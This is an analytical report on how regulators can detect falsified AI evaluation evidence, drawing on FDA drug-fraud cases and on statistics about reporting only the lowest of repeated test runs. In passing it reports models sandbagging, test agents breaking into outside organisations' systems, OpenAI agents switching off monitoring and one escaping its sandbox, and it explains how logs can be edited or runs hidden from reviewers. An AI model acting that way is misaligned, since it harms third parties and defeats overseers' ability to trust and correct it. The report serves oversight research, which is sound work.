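# Detecting falsified AI evaluation evidence by remote review and by on-site inspection

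## What a regulator receives and how it can be false

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The company usually chooses the tests, runs them on its own computers and describes the results in a document called a system card or model report. A regulator judging the model starts from that document and whatever else the company hands over. *Evaluation evidence* means the scores, logs, transcripts and descriptions that a company offers to show what its model can or will do. *Falsification* means deliberately inventing, altering, deleting or leaving out results to make a report misleading.

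The law already relies on such self-reports. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing risks and to follow it (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Drug regulators have relied on manufacturers' own tests for much longer, and their inspectors have learned where those records tend to be unreliable.

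### From one run to one sentence

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could guide a novice through the laboratory work of growing a dangerous virus. The developer gives the model 200 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. A regulator later reads that the model scored 58%, below an expert baseline of 70%, and that it adds little to the existing risk. The steps between the test and what the regulator reads are common in practice, and each one leaves out information.

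The developer first picks a version of the model and the settings. During development, the developer may have the finished model with its safeguards, a copy saved partway through training, and a variant that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Settings include which tools the model can use, how much text it may produce and how many attempts it gets. Logs from Inspect, an open-source evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), give a fair idea of what the computer records at this point. According to AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference list of what an Inspect log contains, the log has fields for the model's name, the generation settings, the software versions and the exact revision of the test's code, and a flag that shows whether the code had changes not yet saved to its history. It has no dedicated field for a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that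 make up the model, so the model field records the name the user gave without confirming which model answered. The final report often gives only a phrase about the settings and a product name for the version.

A *run* is one execution of an evaluation on one version of a model with fixed settings. AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect writes a log for every run, even one that crashes, and that a retry creates a new file beside the old one. The folder for the virus test might hold nine logs: two crashes, three short trials on twenty questions each, one complete run with a scoring fault, and three complete runs that worked. The regulator sees one number, which could be the average of the three runs that worked or the lowest of them.

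For every question, each log records the prompt, the conversation, the use of tools, any errors and any limit that cut the attempt short. These files are the *original record*, meaning the data the computer first captured rather than a printout or summary. They are still incomplete, because by default Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the model's server only for the first few calls and for errors. A summary omits the conversations, so the regulator cannot see why each attempt failed. A model may score zero on a question because it gave a wrong protocol, refused to answer or ran out of its text allowance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, a weak attempt to draw out its abilities, or safeguards that were active during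 the test.

Scoring removes more detail from the record. A human expert or a second AI model marks the written answers, and software combines the marks using a method that can greatly affect the result. If the tested model solves a question in one attempt out of five, its average score on that question is 0.2, but its best-attempt score is 1. The best-attempt score may be the more relevant measure of danger if a user can ask again. The final score also usually leaves out disagreements between markers and the spread between runs.

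Finally, the developer compares 58% with 70% and adds a judgement. To assess that judgement, a reader would need to know who the experts were, how they worked, and what score would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues include all of this in their checklist, along with the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the checklist and found considerable variation between developers. Some omissions are justified, because a sample question about a pathogen can itself be hazardous. In those cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report. Their checklist covers the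 quality of the reporting but not of the tests, so a wholly invented report could satisfy every item.

### Ways the evidence can be false

The crudest method is to invent a result, such as a score for a run that never took place or transcripts that somebody wrote afterwards. An evaluation log is an ordinary data file, so its existence does not prove that a run happened. A cryptographic signature, which ties a file to its issuer and exposes later changes, would at least show who is responsible for the log. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at the evaluation services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI and found that none signs its results.

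A developer can also *alter* the results of a real run, for instance by changing marks from correct to incorrect or cutting an alarming passage from a transcript. Inspect has a function for correcting scores that records the earlier value, who made the change and why. But Inspect also lets a user open a log, edit any part of it and save it to the same location, and AISI gives sample code for doing so. Edits made this way could leave no trace in the file.

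An *undeclared run* is one that took place but does not appear in what the developer submitted. A *deleted run* is an undeclared run that the developer has also removed from its own storage. If the developer left a run out of the submission but did not delete it, the run is still on disk, and a reviewer with the right access could find it.

The developer can also *repeat* the test and report only the best result, which on a test of dangerous capability is, for the developer, the lowest score. Drug inspectors call this practice testing into compliance, and it was part of the fraud at the drug maker Able Laboratories. The reported run is real, and its score is misleading only because the developer left out the other runs.

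The developer may test *a different model* from the one it releases. This is often legitimate, and testing a version without refusals is good practice when the aim is to learn the most a model could do. The report becomes false when the developer hides the difference. McCaslin and colleagues point to reports that give results only for models with safeguards in place, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once users get around the safeguards.

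Finally, a report can *omit conditions* that would change how readers interpret a score, such as a tight limit on answer length, a ban on tools, or a scorer that counted refusals as failures. It can also omit changes to the test itself. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 model, it made a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols open-ended, and explained that it wanted a harder and more realistic test. If OpenAI had not disclosed the change, readers would have compared the score with earlier ones from an easier test and underrated the model.

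A reviewer who examines the file closely has some chance of noticing invented or altered evidence, because it makes the file untrue. Undeclared runs and omitted conditions are harder to detect, since every line of the submission may be accurate. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) describes the same weakness in self-reporting generally, where developers can disclose favourable metrics, leave out unfavourable information or use unrepresentative test sets. To catch an omission, a reviewer needs an independent record of what the submission should contain.

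### Error, poor design and underperformance

Misleading evidence often involves no dishonesty. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes evaluations in which Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and three models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic did not find them until late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to review its own transcripts. Any report from those months that repeated the stated conditions would have been unintentionally false, although the transcripts recorded what had happened.

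Smaller faults are common. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, writes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside teams who repeat a test often find implementation errors, biased scoring, or results that change with small differences in prompt wording. A model's results also vary between runs under identical settings. A reviewer who gets 63% where the developer reported 58% has therefore learned very little about the developer's honesty.

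A poorly designed test fails in another way, by producing accurate numbers that measure the wrong thing. Questions about pathogens may test general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may reward puzzle-solving. A reviewer can find such faults by reading the method, without suspecting anyone of dishonesty. A disputed conclusion is not a sign of fraud either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

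*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the term *sandbagging* for deliberate underperformance, whether the developer holds back a model's performance or the model does so itself. A developer that weakens a test and conceals this falsifies the evidence by omitting test conditions. If the model holds back on its own, the developer may pass on an authentic record of a misleading performance. According to the same paper, it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system. AI systems can also damage records directly. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

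In all these cases, falsification depends on intent, which reviewers can seldom establish from files. A log may be missing because a script deleted crashed runs, an engineer tidied a folder, or a manager wanted a bad result removed.

### The public record so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no established case of a frontier developer falsifying safety evidence that it gave to a regulator. The closest is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, after an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. As Smalley reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about, answering subpoenas largely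 with public material and redacted copies of external messages. According to the lawsuit, however, OpenAI officials did tell the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and faces a problem that every major AI company has identified. Bonta's allegation about the evidence is that OpenAI withheld it, and this has not yet been tested in court.

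The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without the risk assessments that its own framework promises, including one for loss of control. OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied. The US Federal Trade Commission has also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026), but its investigation has produced no finding.

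The lack of a proven case of falsification is weak evidence of good conduct, because few people have been in a position to catch a false submission. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rest on public information, from which outsiders can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

### From a summary report to a visit

*Remote review* means checking evidence without visiting the developer, and *on-site inspection* means checking it on the developer's premises, where the inspector chooses what to look at. In practice they are the ends of a range, and arrangements along it differ in who selects the evidence and whether the reviewer can access the original record.

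A summary report contains only what the developer selected, and the reviewer cannot see the original record. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, 2026), for example, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Raw files are closer to the original record, but they are copies, and the developer decides which to send. On a live video call, the reviewer can ask an employee without warning to open a particular folder, but the employee still controls the screen. Querying the model itself lets the reviewer choose the questions. The answers provide new evidence about the model but not about the developer's earlier runs, and the reviewer must trust that the right model is answering.

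With read-only access to internal systems, a reviewer can search for logs that the developer never offered, within the permissions that the developer has set. An on-site visit also gives inspectors access to the people and the machines. They can question the engineer who ran a test, or watch a test as it happens. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes watching tests as an improvement on self-reporting, but notes that inspectors need enough access to be sure which model is being tested, and that such access brings security risks.

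Distance alone does not determine how much evidence a regulator can check. An on-site inspector who sees only a folder prepared by the company can check less than a remote colleague who can search the company's storage. This is especially true for AI, because evaluation logs are often kept in rented cloud storage, and the premises may hold no records, only the means of logging in.

The deepest access arrangement made public so far dates from October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees. Six METR staff received desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration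 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. A regulator who reads only the published version therefore has, in effect, a summary report written by an outside author.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for audits, with four assurance levels. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lowest level and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible in January 2026.

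### Terms from the drug laboratory

There is no proven case of falsified AI evaluation evidence, so the best evidence on how reviewers catch falsification comes from drug testing. Five terms recur in that field, and each has an imperfect counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Drug-testing term | Nearest AI equivalent | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Chromatography**: a method that separates a mixture into its components and measures each one, to show how much active ingredient or impurity a sample contains | The evaluation: questions, software and scoring | Chemists check the method against reference material of known content. Evaluators have no agreed reference model of known dangerousness. |
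| **Injection**: the feeding of one small portion of dissolved sample into the instrument, which yields one trace | A run | One injection gives one trace. One run can hold hundreds of separately scored answers, and repeating it uses up computing time but no sample. |
| **Specification**: the tests and limits that a product must meet | The capability threshold in a developer's safety framework | A regulator approves a drug's specification. AI developers largely write their own thresholds, and may weigh several results together instead of applying a fixed limit. |
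| **Out-of-specification result**: a test result outside those limits | A score that crosses the threshold | US rules require a drug maker to investigate such a result. SB 53 holds an AI developer to whatever its own framework promises. |
| **Audit trail**: an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted a record, and when | The edit history in an evaluation log | In Inspect the person who makes the edit supplies the author's name and the reason, and can bypass the history by rewriting the file. |

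A reviewer who doubts an old AI evaluation result can ask to test the same model again, because a developer can keep an exact copy for years. Retesting a drug is harder because tablets degrade and laboratories use up their samples.

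## How drug inspectors found deleted and repeated tests

To sell a generic drug, a copy of a medicine already on the market, in the United States, a company has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the copy works like the original. The company supplies most of the evidence, testing the drug in its own laboratory or paying another laboratory to do so. After approval, it sends annual reports with further results. FDA reviewers read these submissions at their desks, and FDA inspectors visit plants and laboratories, often before an approval. At the end of a visit, the inspectors hand over a Form 483, a list of practices they consider objectionable. The form is not a final ruling, and the company can object to it.

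False records from Able Laboratories, Ranbaxy and Cetero Research passed through this system for years. Court papers and FDA documents describe in unusual detail how each company produced clean reports and which records eventually contradicted them.

### Able Laboratories

Able Laboratories, in New Jersey, made generic heart drugs, psychiatric drugs and painkillers. FDA (2005) noted in its Form 483 for the company that Able's annual reports contained only passing results. Able had also used selected results to get permission to drop a test. When it mixed the powder for a painkiller that combined propoxyphene and acetaminophen, it had to sample several places in the mixer to check that the active ingredients had spread evenly. In March 2004 Able asked the FDA to let it stop this testing and enclosed supporting results, but left out the initial failures of twelve batches, some in the mixed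 powder and some in the finished tablets. In one batch, one sample from the mixer contained 238.5% of the intended amount of propoxyphene and another 80.5%, but Able reported a range of 94.7% to 105.2%. The FDA granted the request six months later.

Able Laboratories had passed several pre-approval inspections because the inspectors concentrated on paper records, which looked adequate, and not on the electronic records behind them, according to McDowall's *Able Laboratories Fraud Case* (2025). Redica's *Able Laboratories Inc.*, an entry in a commercial database of inspection documents, lists a Form 483, which records inspectors' objections, dated 22 February 2005. Able continued manufacturing after that inspection. Ten weeks later the FDA returned, this time because an employee had told the agency about the company's practices, according to LCGC Europe's *How Able Are You?* (2007). An inspection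 prompted by a specific suspicion is called a *for-cause inspection*. Four inspectors arrived on 2 May 2005, and by 1 July they had spent 29 days inspecting the company.

Inspectors found the evidence in the software that ran the laboratory's chromatography instruments. Each instrument draws a trace with a peak for each substance, and the software calculates the result from the size of the peak and the weight of the sample. An analyst can therefore change a result without retesting, by adjusting how the software measures the peak or by entering a different weight. In an AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent is to rescore the same transcripts with a more favourable scorer. LCGC Europe reports that when a result failed, staff at Able first reinterpreted the existing trace. If that did not produce a pass, they tested the same sample again, and if that failed too, they tested a new sample. They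 then reported the pass and left out the failure.

The software never overwrote a result, however. An analyst who processed one data file three times left three results in the database, with matching entries in the audit trail. According to McDowall, the audit trail had been running since installation and nobody could switch it off. Able's quality department had not been reviewing it. The inspectors did, and found unreported failures in the electronic files. Their form lists dozens of such results beside the figures Able had reported, including these four:

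| Drug and test | Original result | Limit | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atenolol tablet (heart drug): share of the dose that dissolves | 30.9% | at least 85% | 102.8% |
| Diphenoxylate and atropine tablets: atropine content after 21 months | 78.4% | 80–120% | 90.4% |
| Propoxyphene and acetaminophen tablet: propoxyphene content | 117.8% | 85–115% | 104.2% |
| Prochlorperazine suppositories, 5 mg: highest unknown impurity after 12 months | 0.56% | at most 0.2% | 0.14% |

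McDowall gives the atenolol limit as 90%, but it is 85% on the FDA's own form. Staff sometimes lowered results instead of raising them. When a slow-release tablet for attention deficit disorder dissolved too quickly, they changed the reported figure from 48.9% to 43.4%.

The inspectors also worked out how staff had made some of the substitutions. For one batch of the propoxyphene painkiller, an analyst kept changing the sample weight until the calculated strength rose from 89.9% to 95.9%, which required a weight about 6% too low. For another batch, somebody cut and pasted the headings on the traces so that all the injections would appear to a reviewer to be in sequence. An inspector who checked only the printouts would have seen the falsified versions.

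One finding came from comparing written records with the tablets themselves, without relying on the software. In October 2001 Able had pressed a trial batch of a hydrocodone painkiller. The batch record originally gave the wrong range for tablet thickness, which someone had crossed out and corrected. A data sheet from the research department listed the thickness of sixty tablets, all within the wrong range. Able still had tablets from the batch, and when they were measured on 10 June 2005, their thickness was in the corrected range. The FDA concluded only that it had no assurance that Able recorded such measurements accurately, but the sixty figures are hard to explain unless somebody wrote them to match the specification instead of measuring the tablets.

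Able's written rules should have prevented this. They required staff to investigate any failing result and to set the number of retests before starting them. But the people in charge of enforcing the rules took part in the fraud. As a vice president of Able, Shashikant Shah ran both quality control and the company's dealings with regulators, and supervised as many as 100 employees, according to the FDA order that later barred him from working for drug applicants (*Shashikant Shah*, 2012). He directed false entries in the notebooks for a lithium drug that the FDA approved in April 2003.

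Able stopped making and distributing drugs in May 2005, recalled all 3,184 batches of its products and was bankrupt by October. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reported guilty pleas from six quality control employees, who described a "secret project", directed from the top of the company, to forge notebooks. U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, the criminal charge against one of the managers, dates the conspiracy from about 1999. The FDA had therefore accepted Able's evidence for up to six years after the falsification began.

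### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generic drugs, falsified evidence about how long its products keep. To establish a shelf life, a company stores samples in a chamber at a set temperature and humidity, takes some out after, for example, three, six, nine and twelve months, and tests whether they are still within limits. In its applications and annual reports, Ranbaxy told the FDA how it had stored the samples, when it had tested them and what it had found. An FDA reviewer could check whether these statements were consistent with each other, but not whether they were true.

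The whistleblower was Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive. He said he went to the health authorities after the company failed to correct the problems, according to the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013). One of his lawyers called him the original source of the information behind the government's earlier actions. Thakur filed his lawsuit in 2007, a year after the inspection that exposed the storage problem, so the claim that he helped prompt that inspection depends on the lawyer's more general statement.

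In February 2006 FDA inspectors found hundreds of samples in refrigerators at Ranbaxy's plant in Paonta Sahib, in northern India. FDA (2009) told the company's chief executive that staff had been taking samples out of the stability chambers and refrigerating them until they were tested. Cold generally slows the chemical breakdown that the test is meant to detect, so refrigerating a sample can make a drug look more durable than it is. The logbooks did not record which samples were in the refrigerators, how long they had been there or why. Ranbaxy counted 239 samples that it was using for US applications. It later listed 67 samples, but could only estimate that they had been refrigerated for between 2 and 201 days. Its submissions had described the chambers but never mentioned the refrigerators, so a reviewer had no reason to ask about them.

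When the FDA demanded an explanation, Ranbaxy conceded in August 2006 that some of the test dates it had reported were false. It had done some tests months late, and had reported others as three months apart when it had done them all on one day or within a few days. Ranbaxy and a consultant then compared the reports on the refrigerated samples with the raw data. All 171 reports they checked gave wrong dates, and they found 122 misstated test results. They also found 1,676 errors in 15 applications the FDA had already approved.

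All the results for the refrigerated samples were within limits even after these corrections. The corrected results are still poor evidence about the drug, because refrigerating the samples compromised the test.

Ranbaxy's corrections were also unreliable. After giving the FDA the true test dates for two antimicrobial drugs, it kept filing the false ones in its annual reports. It also sent two sets of corrected reports for the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The July 2007 set disclosed that some samples had spent up to 116 days in cold storage, while the November set omitted this and gave some different dates and results. Three employees had signed off on each set. The FDA found the discrepancies by comparing the two sets, without a visit, but Ranbaxy had sent them only because the inspection forced it to explain itself.

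Inspectors found another falsification in March 2008, when they visited a neighbouring Ranbaxy unit before approving a new product. The production records already in the application contained the signatures or initials of employees who had not been in the building on the dates beside their names. Some of those employees had supposedly verified manufacturing steps.

The FDA acted slowly. According to its *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, the agency sent Ranbaxy a warning letter in June 2006, blocked imports from two plants in September 2008, and in February 2009 applied a policy under which it would normally stop reviewing applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib. In May 2013, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. Of this, $150 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million settled civil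 claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur's share was about $49 million, according to the Associated Press.

How long Ranbaxy misled the FDA depends on which wrongdoing one counts. The company admitted to false statements about test dates in its 2006 and 2007 annual reports. It also admitted that it knew in January 2003 that a batch of the drug Sotret had failed a stability test, but kept distributing the batch in the United States for another 13 months, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. Business Standard reported that the civil settlement covered alleged false claims to government health programmes from April 2003 to September 2010. That period ended more than four years after inspectors opened the refrigerators. CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*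 noted that the government did not allege that the drugs had harmed anyone.

### Cetero Research

Drug companies hired Cetero Research to measure how much of a drug reached patients' blood. They submitted the results to the FDA to show that a generic behaved like the original, or a new form of a drug like an old one. About 100 drugs had won US approval at least partly on tests from Cetero's laboratory in Houston, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The FDA could not tell from its own files which approvals relied on the suspect tests, so it had to ask the applicants.

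Patrick Stone, the FDA's lead inspector, had made many routine visits to Cetero's Houston laboratory over the previous decade. He recalled that other contract laboratories gave him an overwhelming amount of paper, including records of failed tests and explanations of every adjustment. Cetero's files were very clean but often had gaps, and when the inspectors asked about one, Cetero would produce data that should already have been in the file. Stone thought afterwards that he and his colleagues should have asked why. Instruments of this kind often give plainly wrong readings, and chemists then have to abandon the run and document the failure, so having hardly any failures in the files was a sign that something was missing.

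The investigation began when Cashton Briscoe, who operated one of the measuring instruments, wrote to Cetero through a lawyer in April 2009 to say that many chemists were falsifying data. The company paid its chemists by the number of runs they completed in a day, and Briscoe thought some were saving time by copying control readings from one run to another. He had photographs, copies of documents before and after changes, and information about a second filing system where chemists could hide failed runs from inspectors. In June he telephoned the FDA and agreed to meet Stone, but did not turn up and then refused to talk. Two days after the missed meeting, Cetero told the FDA about the allegations and said it had hired an outside auditor. Cetero Research (2011) later stressed that it had reported the problem itself, though it did so only after Briscoe had complained to the company and telephoned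 the agency.

FDA inspectors arrived at Cetero's laboratory in Houston on 3 May 2010. The most damaging evidence in the Form 483 from that visit (FDA, 2010) came from the building's electronic card system, which recorded when each employee came in. A technician has to extract the drug from a blood sample before the sample goes into the instrument, and Cetero's files recorded who did each extraction and when. In at least 1,900 instances between April 2005 and June 2009, the named technician had arrived after the extraction had supposedly begun. To hide this, a forger would have had to change the building's security data as well as the laboratory's paperwork, and apparently nobody had thought to do so.

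The inspectors found the second filing system, but it was harder to interpret. Next to the folder of final results for each study was one labelled "prep", which held electronic records of runs that staff had not entered in the instrument's logbook. Laboratories can legitimately inject something before the real samples, because an instrument needs time to settle. Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA says Cetero faked docs, manipulated samples at lab* (2011) reported Briscoe's allegation that chemists had used these runs to fix results before the official run. Cetero proposed reviewing the prep runs to find out. The FDA objected that the laboratory had no records of which samples had gone into them, so a review could not show whether the runs were for preparing the instrument or fixing results.

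A second team came in December 2010 and found the same practice under the name "equilibration". FDA (2010) reported that in one study the laboratory had performed "equilibration" runs, of 4 to 43 injections each, before 35 of its 36 official runs. In one of them, a chemist had injected samples 1 to 20, then 1 to 6, then 1 to 7, and finally 1, 2 and 1 again. The laboratory had no written procedure explaining this and no document showing what the samples were. In another study, the laboratory had tested a set of samples on 4 April 2009 and most of them again three days later. Staff did not write down a reason for the repeat until September, when the investigation was already under way.

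The short trial runs that AI developers make before a full evaluation pose the same problem for regulators. They may be harmless checks that the software works, or a way to find out which settings give the lowest score. A regulator cannot tell which from a log that does not identify the model or give the reason for the run, even if nobody has deleted the log.

In July 2011 the FDA declared five years of data from the laboratory unreliable, but it narrowed its demands in spring 2012. According to FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*, drug makers had to repeat or reanalyse studies from before March 2008. For studies from the next eighteen months, they could instead submit an independent audit of all the raw and electronic data. The agency accepted the rest without further work. ProPublica found that the FDA had approved at least one more drug based on Houston data in October 2010,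 five months after its own inspectors reported the falsification.

The false records may have done little harm to patients. By spring 2013 the FDA had finished reviewing new submissions for 21 drugs and had found no discrepancy between any original drug and its copy. Cetero's former lawyer said there was no evidence that any result had been wrong, and blamed six employees the company had dismissed. FDA officials defended the quiet handling of the case as proportionate. The European regulator nevertheless withdrew seven medicines that Cetero had tested. The two agencies disagreed about what to do with a drug that is probably sound but is supported by unreliable evidence. An AI regulator that discovers false evidence about a model already in use will face the same decision.

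### Deletion and repetition in later warning letters

The FDA sends a company a warning letter when it considers the violations serious, and many of these letters describe practices like those in the three cases. In May 2014 the FDA released one about a Gujarat plant owned by Sun Pharmaceutical, which was then buying Ranbaxy. Inspectors had found workers there running "trial" analyses of drug samples in November 2013. RAPS's *FDA Warning Letter to Sun Pharma Finds Trash Bags* (2014) explains that laboratories sometimes use such trials to test and retest a sample off the books before recording an official result. Cetero's prep runs allegedly served the same purpose, and in AI evaluation such tests would be called undeclared runs.

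A laboratory with no separate folder for trials can hide a trial inside an official run. McDowall describes analysts who start a run, look at the first one or two injections and abort it if they dislike the numbers, or who report an instrument fault and begin again. He also describes a subtler method, which uses the control samples that laboratories include in a run to show that the instrument is working. FDA guidance lets laboratories discard the whole run if the controls fail. An analyst who dislikes the drug's results can therefore adjust the measurement of the controls until they fail, and record that failure as the reason for discarding the run. McDowall advises comparing each claimed fault with the instrument's own log, and checking that the analyst measured the controls and the samples in the same way. AI developers could use a similar excuse, because there are good reasons to discard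 evaluation runs that crashed or had a faulty scorer.

Analysts can also falsify a result without deleting or repeating tests, by changing how they measure the peaks on the trace. A quarter of the data-integrity violations the FDA cited between 2005 and 2017 involved peak measurement, according to figures McDowall quotes.

The inspectors at Able were lucky that the software had kept everything, because some laboratories still use systems that do not. In March and April 2025 the FDA sent warning letters to International Laboratories Corporation and to Mentha & Allied Products. McDowall lists among the letters' main findings that analysts could delete records, manipulate data and "time travel", which means resetting the computer's clock. With the clock set back, a repeat test can carry the date and time of the test it replaces, and an audit trail that relies on the same clock will also record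 the false time. A laboratory whose analysts can delete records cannot show that its records are complete, even if nobody has deleted any.

Some companies have obstructed inspectors. McDowall cites a warning letter about a quality control manager who told employees to stand shoulder to shoulder and block an FDA investigator's access to parts of the laboratory and its equipment.

### What visits and tips contributed

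Able and Cetero both show that an inspector can be in the building and miss a large fraud. Fierce Biotech's *What prompted the recall at Able Labs?*, written a month after the recall, overstates the failure at Able by asking how the FDA could have inspected the company repeatedly without raising concerns. The FDA had listed objections in February 2005, but they did not stop production. At Cetero, Stone returned for years to files that he later recognised as suspiciously clean. The inspectors at both companies had been reading documents that the company had prepared for them, so they learned little more on site than they could have from copies.

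Ranbaxy is a partial exception, because no document mentioned the refrigerators that held the samples, so someone had to look inside them. Even there, the inspectors learned something new by examining what the company had not prepared for them, as they did with the database at Able and the door-card records at Cetero. The database and the door-card records were electronic, and the companies could in principle have sent copies. LCGC Europe suggested as early as 2007 that regulators might one day review such records over the internet with a video link. But a remote reviewer would have had difficulty knowing that the records existed and that the copies were complete.

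After Able, the FDA rewrote its instructions for pre-approval inspections and made an audit of data integrity one of three objectives. The new instructions took effect in May 2012, but the agency issued them two years early so that it could train its inspectors. A data integrity audit can take a lot of work. At Able, four people needed 29 days, even though an employee had told them something was wrong and the software had preserved the failures.

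An insider provided information in all three cases. Even an incomplete tip could be useful. Briscoe withdrew before meeting anyone from the FDA, but his brief phone call changed how Stone understood files he had already seen. A tip also justifies an effort that a routine visit rarely receives, but it doesn't guarantee speed. Eleven months passed between Briscoe's call and the inspection in Houston. Not every finding started with an insider. The inspectors who noticed the absent employees' signatures at Ranbaxy were on a pre-approval visit, although by then the FDA had good reason to distrust the company.

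These three famous cases probably overstate how often a tip comes first, and they cannot show what share of frauds insiders expose. A whistleblower's lawsuit, a large award and a criminal prosecution create public records, and journalists write about them. An inspector who finds a few deleted tests on an ordinary visit may produce only a Form 483 that few people read.

A more serious limit is that the record leaves out frauds nobody detected. The known cases came to light because someone talked or a record survived, and both were partly luck. If Able's software had let analysts delete their first results, the inspectors might have had little more than an employee's word. If Cetero had used ordinary keys, the false extraction times might have been accepted. The hardest fraud to find would be one by a careful person whose records could be deleted and whose colleagues knew nothing. Inspectors'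 files can be used to show that a method of inspection sometimes works, but not how often it fails or how common such frauds are. The fraud at Able involved at least seven people over about six years, and repeated inspections did not uncover it until an employee spoke up. An engineer may not need an accomplice to remove an unwelcome evaluation run from a folder.

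## How repeated and unreported runs change an AI evaluation score

When a developer repeats a dangerous-capability test and reports only the lowest score, the size of the error depends on how many runs it made and how much the scores vary between them.

### The lowest of ten runs

The lowest of K runs scores above a given value only if every run does. If the runs are independent and each has probability q of scoring above that value, the lowest score is above it with probability q^K and at or below it with probability 1 − q^K. If the scores also follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s* (the typical distance of a run from the mean), the lowest of two runs is on average 0.56*s* below the mean. The gap is 1.16*s* for five runs, 1.54*s* for ten and 2.25*s* for fifty, so the first few repeats have the most effect.

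Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the model solves 30% of them on average, and the developer's safety framework treats a score of 25% or more as dangerous. Under the simplest assumption, that every task has a 30% chance of success on each run, the score follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6 percentage points. A single run scores below 25% about 11% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten runs does so is 1 − 0.886^10, or about 70%, and the lowest of the ten scores averages about 23%. A developer that ran the test ten times would therefore probably have a genuine score below the threshold to report, even though the model's average is above it. The average of all ten runs would fall below 25% less than once in a thousand times.

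The binomial model usually exaggerates the effect, because real tasks differ in difficulty. Tasks that the AI model always solves or never solves add nothing to the variation between runs. If task i has its own success rate p_i, the variance of the number solved is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i). For a given average, that sum is largest when all the rates are equal, as the binomial model assumes. Suppose the AI model always solves 20 of the 100 tasks, never solves 60, and solves the other 20 half the time. The average is still 30%, but the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points. The table compares the two cases.

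| Runs made | Equal tasks: average lowest score | Equal tasks: chance of a run below 25% | Mixed tasks: average lowest score | Mixed tasks: chance of a run below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 11% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 21% | 28.7% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 45% | 27.4% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 22.9% | 70% | 26.6% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 21.4% | 91% | 25.8% | 11% |

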